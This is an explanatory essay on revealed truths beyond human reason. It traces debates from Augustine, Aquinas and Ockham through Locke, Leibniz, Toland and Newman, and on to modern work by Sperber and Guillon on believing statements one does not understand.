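# Revealed truths beyond human reason, and what they suggest about answers people cannot derive or understand

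## What is a revealed truth beyond reason?

A revealed truth beyond reason is a statement that religious believers accept because they believe God has communicated it, and that human beings could not have worked out on their own. Believers often add that nobody fully understands the statement even after hearing it. The standard Christian example is the Trinity, the doctrine that one God exists as three Persons. Jewish, Christian and Muslim philosophers have argued for centuries about how such truths relate to ordinary reasoning.

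The word "revelation" goes back, through Latin, to a Greek term for removing a veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Revelation* (2020) adopts the philosopher George Mavrodes's formula: m reveals a to n by means of k. In the biblical story of Sinai, m is God, n is Moses, a is the law and k is speech. Many twentieth-century theologians objected to treating a as a statement. They held that God reveals himself, not a body of information. The usual answer is that nobody can come to know a person without also learning some truths about them, such as that they exist. The dispute about reason concerns those truths, because only statements can be proved or refuted. In this dispute, then, revelation means truth that God communicates, directly or through prophets or scripture, and that people accept on God's word.

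*Revelation* (2026), a survey by Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, shows that this definition suits some religions better than others. Jews trace the Torah to Sinai, and Muslims hold that the Qur'an is the exact words God sent down to Muhammad between 610 and 632. Christians regard Jesus himself as the fullest revelation. Hindus describe the Vedas, their oldest Sanskrit scriptures, as what ancient sages "heard", and on one view these texts are eternal and have no author. Buddhists make no comparable claim about their founding event, the Buddha's awakening, which they credit to his own reflection. A Buddhist who takes a teaching on trust therefore relies on someone who discovered it.

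Natural reason is what the human mind can work out from experience and argument without revelation. The First Vatican Council's *Dogmatic constitution on the catholic faith* (1870) describes reason and faith as a "twofold order of knowledge", with different sources and partly different objects. Assent is the mind's acceptance of a statement as true. A person can assent because she sees why the statement holds or because she trusts whoever told her. For the council, faith is assent of the second kind, in which believers accept what God reveals on God's authority, without seeing by reason that it is true. The English philosopher John Locke had already described faith similarly in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), as assent to a statement "upon the Credit of the Proposer". He also separated original revelation, the impression God makes directly on someone's mind, from traditional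 revelation, which that person passes on to others in words and which is the kind nearly all believers receive.

A mystery, in the sense that theologians gave the word, is a revealed truth that natural reason could not have discovered and cannot fully grasp once told. The Trinity is the usual specimen, and its difficulty shows up in four short statements:

1. The Father is God.
2. The Son is God.
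3. The Father is not the Son.
4. There is one God.

The full doctrine adds parallel statements about the Holy Spirit, which bring the list to seven in Cary's *Logic of Trinity*, but the four are enough to raise the problem, which depends on what "is" means. If it means identity, as in "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens", then the Son is God only if God is also the Son. And if the Father is God and God is the Son, then the Father is the Son, which contradicts the third statement. If "is" only assigns a kind, as in "Peter is human and Paul is human", the first three statements are consistent, but the Father and the Son look like two gods, which contradicts the fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trinity* (2009) sets out the identity argument in full and notes that nearly all present-day defenders of the doctrine know it well. Most of them reply that the doctrine, rightly understood,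 does not use "is" in the way that produces the contradiction, though they disagree widely about how it does use the word.

### Above reason and against reason

Locke gave the best-known version of an already old distinction between doctrines that are beyond the mind's reach and doctrines that are false. A statement is according to reason if people can find it true or probable by tracing the ideas they get from their senses and from reflection. Locke's example is the existence of one God. A statement is above reason if people cannot derive its truth or probability from those ideas, and here his example is the resurrection of the body. A statement is contrary to reason if it clashes with clear and distinct ideas, as Locke thought the existence of more than one God did.

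The classes determine whether reason or revelation prevails when the two seem to disagree. Locke let nothing override reason where it yields certainty. Nobody can accept that one body is in two distant places at once, whatever the authority for the claim, because nobody can be as sure that God revealed it, or that they have understood the words correctly, as they are that it is impossible. Where reason yields only probability, a genuine revelation prevails because God cannot err. Where reason has nothing to go on, as with the report that some of the angels rebelled, the matter belongs to faith alone. In every case, reason must still judge whether the supposed revelation came from God and what its words mean.

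Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, used the same distinction twenty years later in the *Theodicy* (1710), a defence of God's justice in the face of evil, and tied it to two kinds of necessity. Some truths, such as those of logic and geometry, are absolutely necessary, and denying them is self-contradictory. Others are laws of nature, which hold because God chose them and which God can suspend. A doctrine that contradicts the first kind is against reason and therefore false. One that conflicts only with the second, or with what people are used to seeing, may still be above reason and true. Antognazza (2011) explains in *The Conformity of Faith with Reason in the "Discours Préliminaire"* that this put Leibniz at odds with both the Socinians and the French philosopher Pierre Bayle. The Socinians, Protestants who denied the Trinity, rejected as irrational whatever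 they could not comprehend. Bayle at least professed to believe that people should accept doctrines against which reason has unanswerable objections.

Leibniz held that even the Trinity must obey the rule that if two things are each identical with a third, they are identical with each other. A theologian who suspended that rule to save the doctrine would concede the Socinians' case against it. Leibniz argued instead that the word "God" is ambiguous. In "the Father is God" it stands for a divine Person, while in "there is one God" it stands for the divine substance. This may only shift the difficulty to the meaning of "substance", and the variety of modern theories of the Trinity suggests that it did not settle the matter.

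Bayle objected that anyone who used reason to answer the arguments against the Trinity would have to compare the doctrine with reason's own first principles and find that they agree. Reason would then have reached something that is supposed to be beyond it. Leibniz replied with the legal term "presumption", which means taking something as true until someone proves otherwise. The burden of proof is therefore on the attacker. The defender need only examine each argument, ask for proof of each premise, and point out any word that changes meaning partway through, and does not have to show how God can be three and one.

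The reply is sound, since a person can find the flaw in an argument without being able to prove the opposite conclusion, but it has two limits. First, a defender who says that a word has shifted its meaning must understand the word well enough to tell the meanings apart, so they must already have some grasp of the doctrine. Second, presumption does not favour one doctrine over another. Antognazza points out that one may equally presume the possibility of a triune God and of a God without any inner distinction. To choose between them, Leibniz needed what he called motives of credibility, the historical and other evidence that a given revelation is authentic, and he granted that this evidence yields only moral certainty.

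### Three gaps

A person may be unable to derive a revealed truth, unable to check it, or unable to understand it. The word "incomprehensible" is imprecise because it covers all three conditions, which often occur separately.

Suppose a bookkeeper multiplies 7,943 by 6,887 and announces 54,703,441. Most listeners could not have worked out that number in their heads. They lack only the derivation, because they know exactly what the number means and can test it. The last digits, 3 and 7, multiply to 21, so the answer must end in 1, and a calculator will confirm the other digits.

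A friend's report of a private conversation is different. She says that her brother, the week before he died, told her he regretted leaving home. The listener understands the report, but he could not have reached it by reasoning, because it depended on what the brother chose to say. He can't check it either, since nobody else was in the room. He can ask whether his friend is honest and has a good memory, and that may give him excellent grounds for belief, but he is then examining his friend's reliability and not the conversation itself.

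The difference between knowing that a claim is true and understanding it is easiest to see in a theorem whose terms are unfamiliar. "Every compact Hausdorff space is normal" is a standard result in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which features of a shape survive stretching. A reader who has never studied topology can find the sentence in several textbooks and be quite sure that it is true. But he would have only the vaguest idea of what it means, and could not say what would be different if it were false.

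Revealed truths fall into these gaps in different combinations. The resurrection of the dead resembles the friend's report because the idea is clear enough, but nobody could have inferred it and nobody can test it yet. The natural philosopher Robert Boyle, writing in the same year as Locke, put a group of doctrines in this category. According to *Above Reason Propositions and Contradiction in the Religious Thought of Robert Boyle* (Marko, 2014), Boyle thought that these doctrines mostly depend on God's free decisions, and he compared them to things in the heavens that anyone could see with a telescope. People could not discover them unaided but could easily understand them once shown. He added that a statement is undiscoverable because of the observer's situation, which is not evidence for or against its truth.

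The Trinity shows all three gaps, though the second is only partial. No observation could confirm the doctrine, but a critic can check its statements for contradictions, and finding one would refute it. Finding none would show only that the doctrine is possible. According to the theologian Oliver Crisp, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, believers also have no clear concept of what "person" and "essence" mean in the doctrine. He treats both words as placeholders, with "person" naming whatever there are three of in God and "essence" naming whatever there is only one of.

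A mystery is hard to understand for a different reason than the theorem. A student can learn to understand the theorem with a year of topology, because textbooks define its unfamiliar terms using familiar ones. Locke argued that words cannot do more than this. If God showed one man the sensations of creatures on Jupiter who had a sixth sense, the man could no more convey them in words than one could describe colour to someone blind from birth. A revelation that reaches people in words must therefore use ideas they already have. "Father", "Son" and "one" are all familiar, and the difficulty is in how the doctrine combines them. The everyday cases also differ from a mystery in that somebody has the knowledge first-hand. The bookkeeper did the sum, the friend heard her brother and the topologist understands the proof. No human being knows a mystery in this way, at least in this life.

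Much confusion in the older debate comes from using "above reason" in different senses. For Locke, a truth is above reason if people cannot derive it by reason. Both examples in his chapter on faith, the rebel angels and the resurrection, are things a child can picture. For Leibniz, a truth is above reason if people cannot comprehend it, meaning that they cannot see how it comes about. Boyle covered both senses and divided the incomprehensible into three kinds. The first is things people cannot conceive clearly, such as God's infinity. The second is things they cannot explain, such as how God creates a soul. He called the third kind "unsociable" because people cannot see how to reconcile these things with others they accept, as with God's foreknowledge and human freedom. Scholars disagree about this third kind. Jan Wojcik reads Boyle as asking believers to accept real violations of logic,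 while Marko argues that he meant only apparent ones, which may rest on an assumption nobody has noticed. Marko's reading fits better with Boyle's insistence that a truth above reason need not be against it.

An oracle is a source that gives people answers without the means to derive them. It raises the same questions as a revealed truth, because its hearers may also hold a true answer that they can neither check nor fully understand. Boyle argued for listening anyway, because people who reject whatever they cannot discover for themselves give up the benefits of messages from a "more discerning Intellect".

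### Who held what

Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, described belief as thinking with assent, and the catechism of the Catholic Church still quotes his warning about God that "If you understood him, it would not be God". In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury started from belief and sought understanding. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith*, the twelfth-century Muslim philosopher Averroes found no philosophical case for the survival of the individual soul but believed in it by faith, while his Jewish contemporary Maimonides taught that people come closer to knowing God by learning what God is not. A century later, Thomas Aquinas divided truths about God into those that reason can reach and those, such as the Trinity, that it cannot. William of Ockham then put even God's existence in the second group. Among the Protestant reformers, Martin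 Luther limited what reason could contribute to faith, and John Calvin based certainty on the inner testimony of the Holy Spirit. Bayle and, in the nineteenth century, Søren Kierkegaard represent fideism, the view that faith does not depend on reason or may oppose it. Locke and Leibniz accepted truths above reason but none against it, as did the First Vatican Council. In the twentieth century, the logical positivists rejected a separate domain of faith because they held that every meaningful statement is open to rational examination. Philosophers of religion still argue about mystery. James Anderson defends belief in doctrines that look contradictory, arguing that people should expect apparent contradictions when finite minds think about God. Dale Tuggy objects that God's greatness does not by itself make these likely, since God also chooses what to reveal and could have prevented the confusion.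 Anderson answers that he need not know why God would permit it, so long as it is not very improbable that God would.

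## Why did Aquinas think some truths lie out of reason's reach?

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), a Dominican friar, believed philosophers had already proved that there is one God, but that nobody could ever prove the Trinity. He thought this limit comes from the way human beings learn about anything.

In *The Summa Against the Gentiles*, written between 1259 and 1264, Aquinas starts from the principle that people's understanding of what a thing is limits what they can know about it. Someone who fully grasps what a triangle is can, in principle, work out every fact about triangles. In his view, nobody grasps God this way, because human knowledge in this life begins with the senses, which perceive only things God has made, and those things fall short of their maker. From them a person can infer that a first cause exists and learn a little about it, but not what it is in itself.

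### The argument about the Trinity

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae*, the textbook for beginners that he started in 1266, applies this principle to the Trinity in four steps:

1. Natural reason can know God only from created things, as people know a cause from its effects.
2. Reason can therefore know about God only what must be true of him as the source of those things.
3. The power to create belongs to all three Persons in common.
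4. Reason can therefore know what belongs to God as one, but cannot know what distinguishes the Persons.

On this account the Persons differ only in their origin. The Father comes from no one, the Son comes from the Father, and the Holy Spirit comes from both. These relations hold within God, and nothing in the world varies with them, because Aquinas claims that the Persons create in common. Similarly, if the partners in a law firm wrote every letter jointly and signed it with the firm's name, a client could learn a good deal about the firm from its letters but never learn how many partners it has. A real firm's letters would probably contain some clue, such as one partner's preference for long sentences, but on Aquinas's account creation contains none.

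That claim is itself Christian doctrine. Nobody could know that three Persons create together without already knowing that there are three, so the argument gives an outsider no reason to think that a Trinity exists beyond reason's reach. It does imply that, if the doctrine is true, believers should not expect to find evidence of it in nature, so nature cannot support the doctrine and the lack of evidence there does not count against it.

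Other theologians disagreed about where reason has to start. Anselm had argued for God's existence from the concept of God alone, and according to Freddoso, in *Ockham on Faith and Reason*, Aquinas rejected both that argument and the assumption that people begin with an adequate concept of God. Richard of St Victor, a theologian of the twelfth century, believed that even necessary arguments could be found for the truths of faith. Aquinas considers three arguments for the Trinity and answers each of them:

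- Infinite goodness must give itself infinitely, and God does so when one divine Person comes from another. Aquinas replies that creation already displays infinite goodness, because making something out of nothing takes infinite power. What God makes need only receive as much goodness as it can hold.
- Nobody can enjoy a good thing without company, so God must have company. Aquinas replies that this is true only of beings whose own goodness is incomplete.
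- The human mind forms an inner word and loves, so there must be a Word and a Love in God. Aquinas replies that "intellect" does not mean quite the same thing in God as in people.

Aquinas allowed that such arguments can support the doctrine for someone who already accepts it, much as astronomers' epicycles accounted for the movements of the heavens without ruling out another theory.

The reply about intellect creates a difficulty for Aquinas's other arguments. Freddoso notes that Aquinas also argued from creatures to God's perfections, and held that words for these perfections apply to God literally, though by analogy. Aquinas therefore needed the likeness between creatures and God to be close enough for his own proofs but too distant for a proof of the Trinity. This position is possible, but he has to defend it case by case.

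Aquinas also considered a historical objection, that pagans had discovered the Trinity without revelation. Aristotle connected the number three with honouring God. Augustine had read Platonic books that taught, in different words, that "in the beginning was the Word". The legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus wrote that a monad begot a monad. Aquinas answered that Aristotle was only reporting the use of the number three in ancient sacrifices and prayers, that the Platonists' "word" was the pattern by which God made things, and that the second monad was the world. In each case he picked the reading his argument needed, but the Platonic example does support him. The Platonists placed a second substance, which they called mind, beneath the first being, and had no third substance to match the Holy Spirit. This was a different doctrine from the Trinity, and Christians regarded it as an error when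 Origen and Arius adopted something like it. Aquinas granted that philosophers knew of God's power, wisdom and goodness. Christians associate these with the Father, the Son and the Spirit respectively, but they belong to God as one.

Aquinas thought that people could not have discovered the Trinity by reason, but needed to know about it to think correctly about creation. The teaching that God made everything by his Word rules out the idea that he had to create, and the teaching that love proceeds within God shows that he did not create out of need. Above all, Aquinas thought people needed to know about the Trinity to understand their salvation, which Christians believe the Son and the Holy Spirit bring about.

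Even revelation does not remove the limit entirely. A Church Life Journal essay on the *Summa Theologiae* discusses a passage where Aquinas writes that people do not know what God is even by revelation, and that grace joins them to God "as to one unknown". He adds that revelation shows people more of God's effects, and higher ones, and lets them say things about God that they could not learn by reason, such as that God is three and one. The essay concludes that the Trinity is not additional information about God, which seems too strong, because a statement that people could not otherwise have made is information in the ordinary sense. A simpler reading is that believers gain a true statement about God's nature without being able to see that nature.

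### Why a bad proof is worse than none

Aquinas warned against trying to prove the Trinity for two reasons. He thought the attempt detracts from the dignity of faith, which concerns unseen things that exceed human reason. He also thought unconvincing arguments expose believers to ridicule, because unbelievers "suppose that we stand upon such reasons". In *Of God and His Creatures*, an English translation of his earlier *Summa*, he adds that weak arguments would strengthen opponents in their error. He would still offer probable arguments to people who already believe, for their exercise and consolation.

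The warning about ridicule also applies outside theology, since someone who hears one bad argument for a claim will often conclude that its defenders have nothing better. The warning about dignity makes sense only once Aquinas has shown that no sound proof of the Trinity is available. If there were one, it would be strange to withhold it to preserve the dignity of faith.

Aquinas thought that how a believer should defend a doctrine that reason cannot prove depends on the audience. If people accept the authority of scripture, the believer can show them what it teaches. For everyone else, it is enough to show that the doctrine is not impossible. In the opening question of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas adds an intermediate case, heretics, who accept part of revelation. A theologian can argue with them from a doctrine they accept to one they deny. With someone who accepts no revelation, the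 theologian can only answer objections.

Aquinas was confident that every argument against the faith can be answered. He argued that the principles reason knows by nature are certainly true, that God has confirmed the faith, and that one truth cannot contradict another, so any argument against the faith must contain a mistake. But this conclusion depends on already accepting that the faith is true, so an outsider has to judge each objection and each answer on its merits.

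Answering every known objection also doesn't show that a doctrine is possible. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. Nobody could refute him for almost two centuries, but the conjecture had been impossible all along. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Aquinas's rule is therefore most useful in debate, where it lets believers answer objections without offering a proof that nobody can give. William of Ockham, an English Franciscan who wrote about half a century later, doubted that believers could always meet even this standard. On Freddoso's reading, he thought the Trinity conflicts with the best theory of relations that unaided reason can construct.

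### What believing is

If reason cannot settle whether God is three Persons, something else must settle the believer's mind. Aquinas explains what it is in a later part of the *Summa*, online as New Advent's *Question 2. The act of faith*. He adopts Augustine's definition of belief as thinking with assent, and takes "thinking" to mean that the mind is still inquiring and does not yet see the truth clearly. A believer therefore holds a statement as firmly as someone who has a proof of it, but sees its truth no more clearly than someone who only has an opinion.

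The differences are easier to follow with a single example, a pupil learning about triangles.

| State of mind | How firmly she holds the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | She leans neither way. | She hears that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and has no idea whether they do. |
| Suspicion | She leans one way for a slight reason. | She measures one triangle roughly and gets about 180. |
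| Opinion | She accepts it but fears that it may be false. | She measures fifty triangles and gets about 180 each time. |
| Understanding | She is certain as soon as she knows what the words mean. | She sees that a triangle has three sides. |
| Demonstrated knowledge | She is certain because she has followed a proof. | She derives the sum of the angles from the principles of geometry. |
| Belief | She is firm, although she does not see why it is true. | She takes her teacher's word for it without reservation. |

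Aquinas explains this more fully in *Question Fourteen* of his disputed questions on truth. The intellect by itself is free to go either way on a question, and only two things can move it to one side. One is the matter itself, when its truth is obvious or follows from something obvious. The other is the will, which can choose to assent because assenting seems good or fitting, as it does whenever people believe someone because that seems proper or useful. In religious faith, God's promise of eternal life moves the will.

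When the pupil follows a proof, her thinking produces her assent, and the assent brings her thinking to rest. A believer's assent comes from the will, so the thinking continues alongside it. Aquinas describes the believer's intellect as unsatisfied and even "held captive", because something outside it has fixed its answer. Contrary thoughts can therefore occur to people about what they believe most firmly, though he thought this could not happen to someone who has a proof.

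Aquinas thought faith differed from wishful thinking because believers look into whether God has spoken, and he counted miracles as evidence that God has. In *The Summa Theologica* (the 1947 English edition), he says that nobody would believe unless they saw, from signs or something similar, that they ought to. By contrast, a man who will receive a thousand pounds if he believes that the number of stars is even has a motive to believe it but no evidence.

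That answers the charge that believers have no grounds for belief, but if the signs make it only probable that God has spoken, completely firm assent goes beyond what they support. Aquinas attributes the remaining firmness to a God-given light of faith that inclines people to assent to what belongs to the faith and reject what does not. This may satisfy a believer as an account of their own certainty, but an outsider cannot use it to tell certainty that God has given from certainty that merely feels the same.

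Because belief excludes seeing, Aquinas concluded that one person cannot both believe and know the same thing in the same respect. But one person can know what another believes. A philosopher who has proved that there is one God knows it, while her neighbour believes it. Angels already see the Trinity, which human beings believe and hope to see one day.

### Why reveal what reason can prove?

Aquinas thought that reason could prove God's existence and unity, but he held that God was right to reveal them as well. New Advent's text gives three reasons. First, the study that proves God's existence presupposes many others and comes last in a person's education, so people who relied on it would not know God until late in life. Second, many people lack the ability, time or energy for such study and would never know God without revelation. Third, reason alone could not make people certain about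 God, because philosophers have made mistakes and contradicted one another even about human affairs, and reason is weaker still when it deals with God.

*Of God and His Creatures* describes the students Aquinas had in mind. Some people have no aptitude for study, others have property to manage, and others are lazy. The young are too agitated by their passions to think well about such matters. Even people who meet a sound proof may keep doubting it, because they do not see its force and they notice that people reputed to be wise disagree.

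The last point helps explain an apparent inconsistency in Aquinas, who says both that philosophers have proved God's existence and that reason is unreliable about God. Freddoso points out that the passage on reason's failings comes only a few chapters before Aquinas's most sophisticated proof of an unmoved mover. The two claims are consistent if a sound proof can leave most of its readers uncertain, as happens in mathematics classes.

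The arguments from speed and reach are good ones as long as the source is reliable. They don't depend on mystery, since they would justify telling people any important truth that takes decades to work out. The argument from certainty is less secure. Even if God cannot lie, as Aquinas says, people who turn to revelation to avoid the disagreements of philosophers will find that believers disagree about which revelation is genuine.

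None of these reasons explains why God would reveal the Trinity, which reason could never prove. In the *Summa*'s opening question, *The Nature and Extent of Sacred Doctrine*, Aquinas argues that the purpose of human life is God, who exceeds human reason. People must know this purpose before they can direct their actions towards it, so God had to reveal it. The argument depends on the belief that human life has such a purpose. Someone who thinks that nature equips people with everything they need will not think revelation is necessary.

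### Theology as a borrowing science

Medieval universities taught theology as a branch of learning, and Aquinas had to explain what kind of learning it could be. He used "science" to mean certain knowledge of conclusions that a person has proved. Such proofs must start from principles, and the principles of arithmetic are evident to anyone who understands them. Theology starts from the articles of faith, the main points of Christian belief, which are not evident and which many people reject.

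Aquinas answers that some sciences borrow their principles from a higher one. The study of perspective borrows from geometry, and music borrows from arithmetic. Theology likewise takes its principles from God's knowledge, which the blessed in heaven share.

Music offers a simple example of such borrowing. Two-thirds of a string sounds a fifth higher than the whole string, three-quarters sounds a fourth higher, and half sounds an octave higher. To explain why a fifth followed by a fourth makes an octave, a musician needs the fact that 3/2 × 4/3 = 2. She can take that fact from a mathematician and reason correctly about strings without knowing how to prove anything about ratios. A theologian likewise reasons from the articles of faith to further conclusions without proving the articles themselves. Aquinas's example is St Paul, who argues from the resurrection of Christ to the resurrection of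 everyone.

This sort of trust also exists outside religion. In *Thomas Aquinas on Non-Theological Faith*, Peters finds in another of Aquinas's works an "epistemic faith" by which people accept the principles of an ordinary science. Scholars disagree about how literally Aquinas meant the comparison with theology. In an early work, translated in the blog post *Aquinas on subalternation of theology* (2008), he says only that theology is "as it were" a subordinate science, ranking below God's knowledge because people know imperfectly what God knows perfectly. *On the Alleged Subalternate Character of Sacra Doctrina in Aquinas* (2003) disputes the usual view that he classed theology as a subordinate science, and argues that he wanted only to show that a chain of proof can start from a belief. In *Sacra doctrina as Imperfect Science quoad nos in Thomas Aquinas*, Romero Carrasquillo (2017) defends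 a middle position, that theology is a science, but an imperfect one for human beings.

The comparison fails at an important point, because the musician could learn arithmetic. If she doubts the mathematician's answer, she can check it herself, and even if she never does, plenty of other people have. A believer cannot learn in this life what God knows. Aquinas accepted this, and compared the believer to a pupil who must trust a teacher before understanding, though the believer comes to understand only in heaven. Theology's borrowed principles are therefore evident to someone, as music's are, but not to anyone the theologian can consult or check.

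Aquinas also held that theology may judge all the other sciences, whereas a musician who borrows from arithmetic has no authority to correct geometers. Anything in another science that contradicts theology is, on his view, false. This follows if theology's principles really come from God. But a mistake about what God has revealed would then spread into every other field, and theologians would have no independent way to detect the original mistake.

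Ockham objected to the comparison for a different reason. He agreed that some sciences borrow from others but denied that borrowing gives anyone knowledge. As Freddoso translates him, it is "absurd" for me to claim scientific knowledge because you know principles that I accept on your word. By this standard, a musician who has never studied ratios does not know why a fifth and a fourth make an octave. Until she learns the arithmetic, she has only a correct argument from something she believes. The theologian is in the same position but has no prospect of learning the principles.

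Aquinas's best answer is that certainty has two senses. Faith is more certain than the sciences when judged by its cause, because it rests on God's truth while they rest on fallible human reason, but less certain when judged by how fully the mind grasps its object. Aquinas thought the cause matters more. He blamed people's doubts about the articles of faith on the weakness of the human intellect, which he compared to an owl's eye dazzled by the sun. He added that a slight knowledge of the highest things is more desirable than a complete knowledge of lesser ones.

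Ockham replied that this confuses how firmly people hold a belief with how evident it is to them. Believers may hold the articles of faith more firmly than anything else, but that does not make the articles evident, and conclusions drawn from them are no more evident than the articles themselves. He seems to be right. A reliable source makes a belief safe to hold, but it does not give the believer insight into why the belief is true. Aquinas never claimed that it did, and Freddoso regards this part of the quarrel as largely verbal. Freddoso thinks the real disagreement is over how much of Christian doctrine reason can prove or defend.

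Ockham also imagined an unbeliever thoroughly trained in theology. This person could explain the doctrines, draw out their consequences and answer heretics as well as any believer, but would plainly lack scientific knowledge of God. Freddoso suggests that one could reserve the word "science" for people who accept the principles. The believer and the unbeliever would then differ only in their assent, which for Aquinas comes from the will and from grace, not from skill in theology.

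## What does a person believe who accepts a statement without understanding it?

Ockham's trained unbeliever understands Christian doctrines without accepting them, whereas many believers accept doctrines they could not explain. In *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696), John Toland argued that such people do not really believe the doctrines. The book drew some fifty replies, and the Irish Parliament ordered the hangman to burn it.

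Mossner (1967), in *Toland, John (1670–1722)*, quotes Toland's best-known example. A man has infallible assurance that there is such a thing in nature as a Blictri, but he has no idea what a Blictri is. Toland asked whether this man could justly think himself wiser than his neighbours. The argument behind the question has five steps:

1. People can believe or deny only what they have some idea of.
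2. The man has no idea what a Blictri is, so he has no idea what "a Blictri exists" says.
3. He therefore cannot believe that a Blictri exists, however reliable his informant.
4. A mystery is a doctrine that people have no idea of, even after hearing it.
5. Nobody can therefore believe a mystery.

Toland concluded that the gospel contains no mysteries, because God speaks to people to inform them and an unintelligible message would inform nobody.

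Toland did not object to revelation itself. He accepted that God had told people about the creation and the Last Judgement, which nobody could have discovered alone. When a man says he has found a treasure, his hearers learn something they could not have worked out, and they understand it at once. Toland also did not demand complete understanding. He wrote that he understood nothing better than the table he was writing on, though he could not count its parts.

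The man in the example does learn something. If he later finds a crate with "Blictri" on the lid, he has some reason to think that it isn't empty. Toland could grant this, since it hardly makes the man wiser. The fourth step is easier to attack, because "Blictri" is a nonsense word that ancient logicians used as an example of a sound without meaning, whereas "the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit are one" consists of words that most children know. But familiar words do not always express a thought when they are combined. Toland's example was a ball that is white and black at once, and he held that anyone who describes such a ball says "just nothing". To answer him, a believer has to show how much a person must understand to believe something.

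### Believing a statement and believing that it is true

The English theologian John Henry Newman argued in his *Grammar of Assent* (1870) that to assent to a statement, a person must understand its predicate, which gives the information, but need not know anything beforehand about its subject. In *Chapter 2. Assent considered as Apprehensive* (online at Newman Reader), he imagines a child who asks what lucern (alfalfa) is. If someone answers that it is "medicago sativa, of the class Diadelphia and order Decandria" and the child repeats this, he is talking like a parrot. If someone instead tells him that lucern is food for cattle and shows him some cows grazing, he can genuinely assent, although he has never seen the plant.

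By Newman's rule, the man in Toland's example does believe that "a Blictri exists", because the unknown word is the subject and everyone knows roughly what it is to exist. He has just learned very little. In statements about the Trinity, the difficult word is often in the predicate, as in "the Son is consubstantial with the Father". The odd result is that Newman's rule makes it harder to count as believing the doctrine than as believing that a Blictri exists.

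According to Newman, the child cannot assent to "lucern is medicago sativa", but he can assent to "it is true that lucern is medicago sativa", because he knows what "true" means. He can also assent to the truth of his mother's word, if she told him so. Newman thought the child would hold all these beliefs without reserve, but would hold the one about his mother most strongly, because he knows and loves her.

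A person who accepts a statement without understanding it believes that the statement is true, and usually that its source is reliable. Half-understood belief means accepting that a statement is true without a definite grasp of what it says. Toland was right that the child does not believe the botanical fact itself, but if he thought the child could believe nothing at all, he was wrong, because the child can still believe that the statement is true.

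French anthropologist Dan Sperber's *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997) describes how such beliefs might work in the mind. People use most of their beliefs, which Sperber calls intuitive, as premises without thinking about where they got them. For example, a traveller told by a railway employee that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45 may soon forget the employee, but she will remember the time and plan her evening around it. Other beliefs, which Sperber calls reflective, stay attached to the reasons for accepting them, as if in quotation marks.

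Sperber's example is a boy named Bob, whose Sunday school teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Bob knows each word, but has only the vaguest idea of what the whole sentence might mean. He intuitively believes that it must be true, "whatever this means". Sperber gives two reasons why Bob does not take the sentence out of its quotation marks and use it like the train time. Doing so would be risky, because contradictions could slip in among his other beliefs without his noticing. It may also be impossible, because Bob's concepts, combined in that way, do not form a definite thought.

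Half-understood beliefs are common outside religion. Lisa, another pupil in Sperber's examples, has always taken "Sun" to be the name of one object, and then hears her science teacher say there are millions of suns. She works out that there must be many things like the Sun, and waits to learn what else the teacher means. In Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber describes a child who first hears of negative numbers. They don't fit her idea of a number, but she accepts them because she doesn't question her teacher's authority in the matter. Both children will probably come to understand these ideas as well as their teachers do, whereas Bob's teacher may be unable to say much more about the Trinity than Bob can.

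François Recanati, a French philosopher of language, denies that half-understood belief is a special kind of belief. On his view, the sentence Lisa accepts has a definite meaning because she is using "suns" in whatever sense her teacher uses it. He thinks she believes the sentence in the ordinary way, although she could not explain what it says. In *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, Moya and Grimaltos (2013) argue that a person can consider a statement true without properly believing it. Sperber objects to such a strict use of "belief" because it would exclude many of the beliefs anthropologists study, and would exclude mysteries by definition.

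Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word, but Recanati's view would also undermine Toland's first premise. If people can borrow a word's meaning from someone else, they can believe things they have no clear idea of. People can borrow the meaning of "suns" because astronomers know what a sun is, but no human being has a full understanding of a mystery for others to borrow. A believer can reply that God has it. But "person" and "substance" are human words, and they have a definite meaning in the doctrine only if the theologians who chose them gave them one.

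### Meaning before contradiction

*Mysterianism and the Problem of Meaninglessness* (Jean-Baptiste Guillon, 2022) argues that the real problem with the Trinity is meaning, and that the apparent contradiction distracts people from it. Two statements can seem to conflict only if people attach some meaning to each. A competent theologian answers the identity argument by saying that "is God" never had either of the senses that cause the trouble. This removes the contradiction, but a critic can fairly ask what "is God" does mean. Anderson's defence of doctrines that look contradictory does not answer that question.

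Guillon compares accepting a statement without understanding it to holding a folded note that a reliable friend says contains true information. You can believe that the sentence inside is true without knowing what it says. If you open the note and read "Robert loves Lisa", you come to believe something about Robert. Guillon calls the first state verbal belief and doubts that most Christians have much more than this when they use words like "consubstantial". He quotes the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner's complaint that Christians confess the Trinity but are "almost mere 'monotheists'" in practice. Guillon finds this alarming because Christian theology normally treats some beliefs as necessary for salvation, and a person who accepts only the wording of those beliefs does not hold them.

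Guillon suggests two signs that a person has grasped a sentence. One is insight, the experience of seeing what it means. The other is the ability to draw conclusions from it. By either measure, he argues, one of the leading solutions to the logical problem of the Trinity leaves people understanding less than before. In that solution, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposes that sameness depends on the kind of thing in question, so the Father and the Son can be the same god but different persons. We ordinarily reason that if Karol Wojtyla is the same person as John Paul II, and each is a man, then they are the same man. By the same pattern, if the Father is the same god as the Son, and each is a person, then they are the same person. Van Inwagen avoids this conclusion by rejecting the pattern. Guillon points out that anyone can avoid contradiction by giving up inferences, and that a person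 who gave them all up would be consistent but understand nothing.

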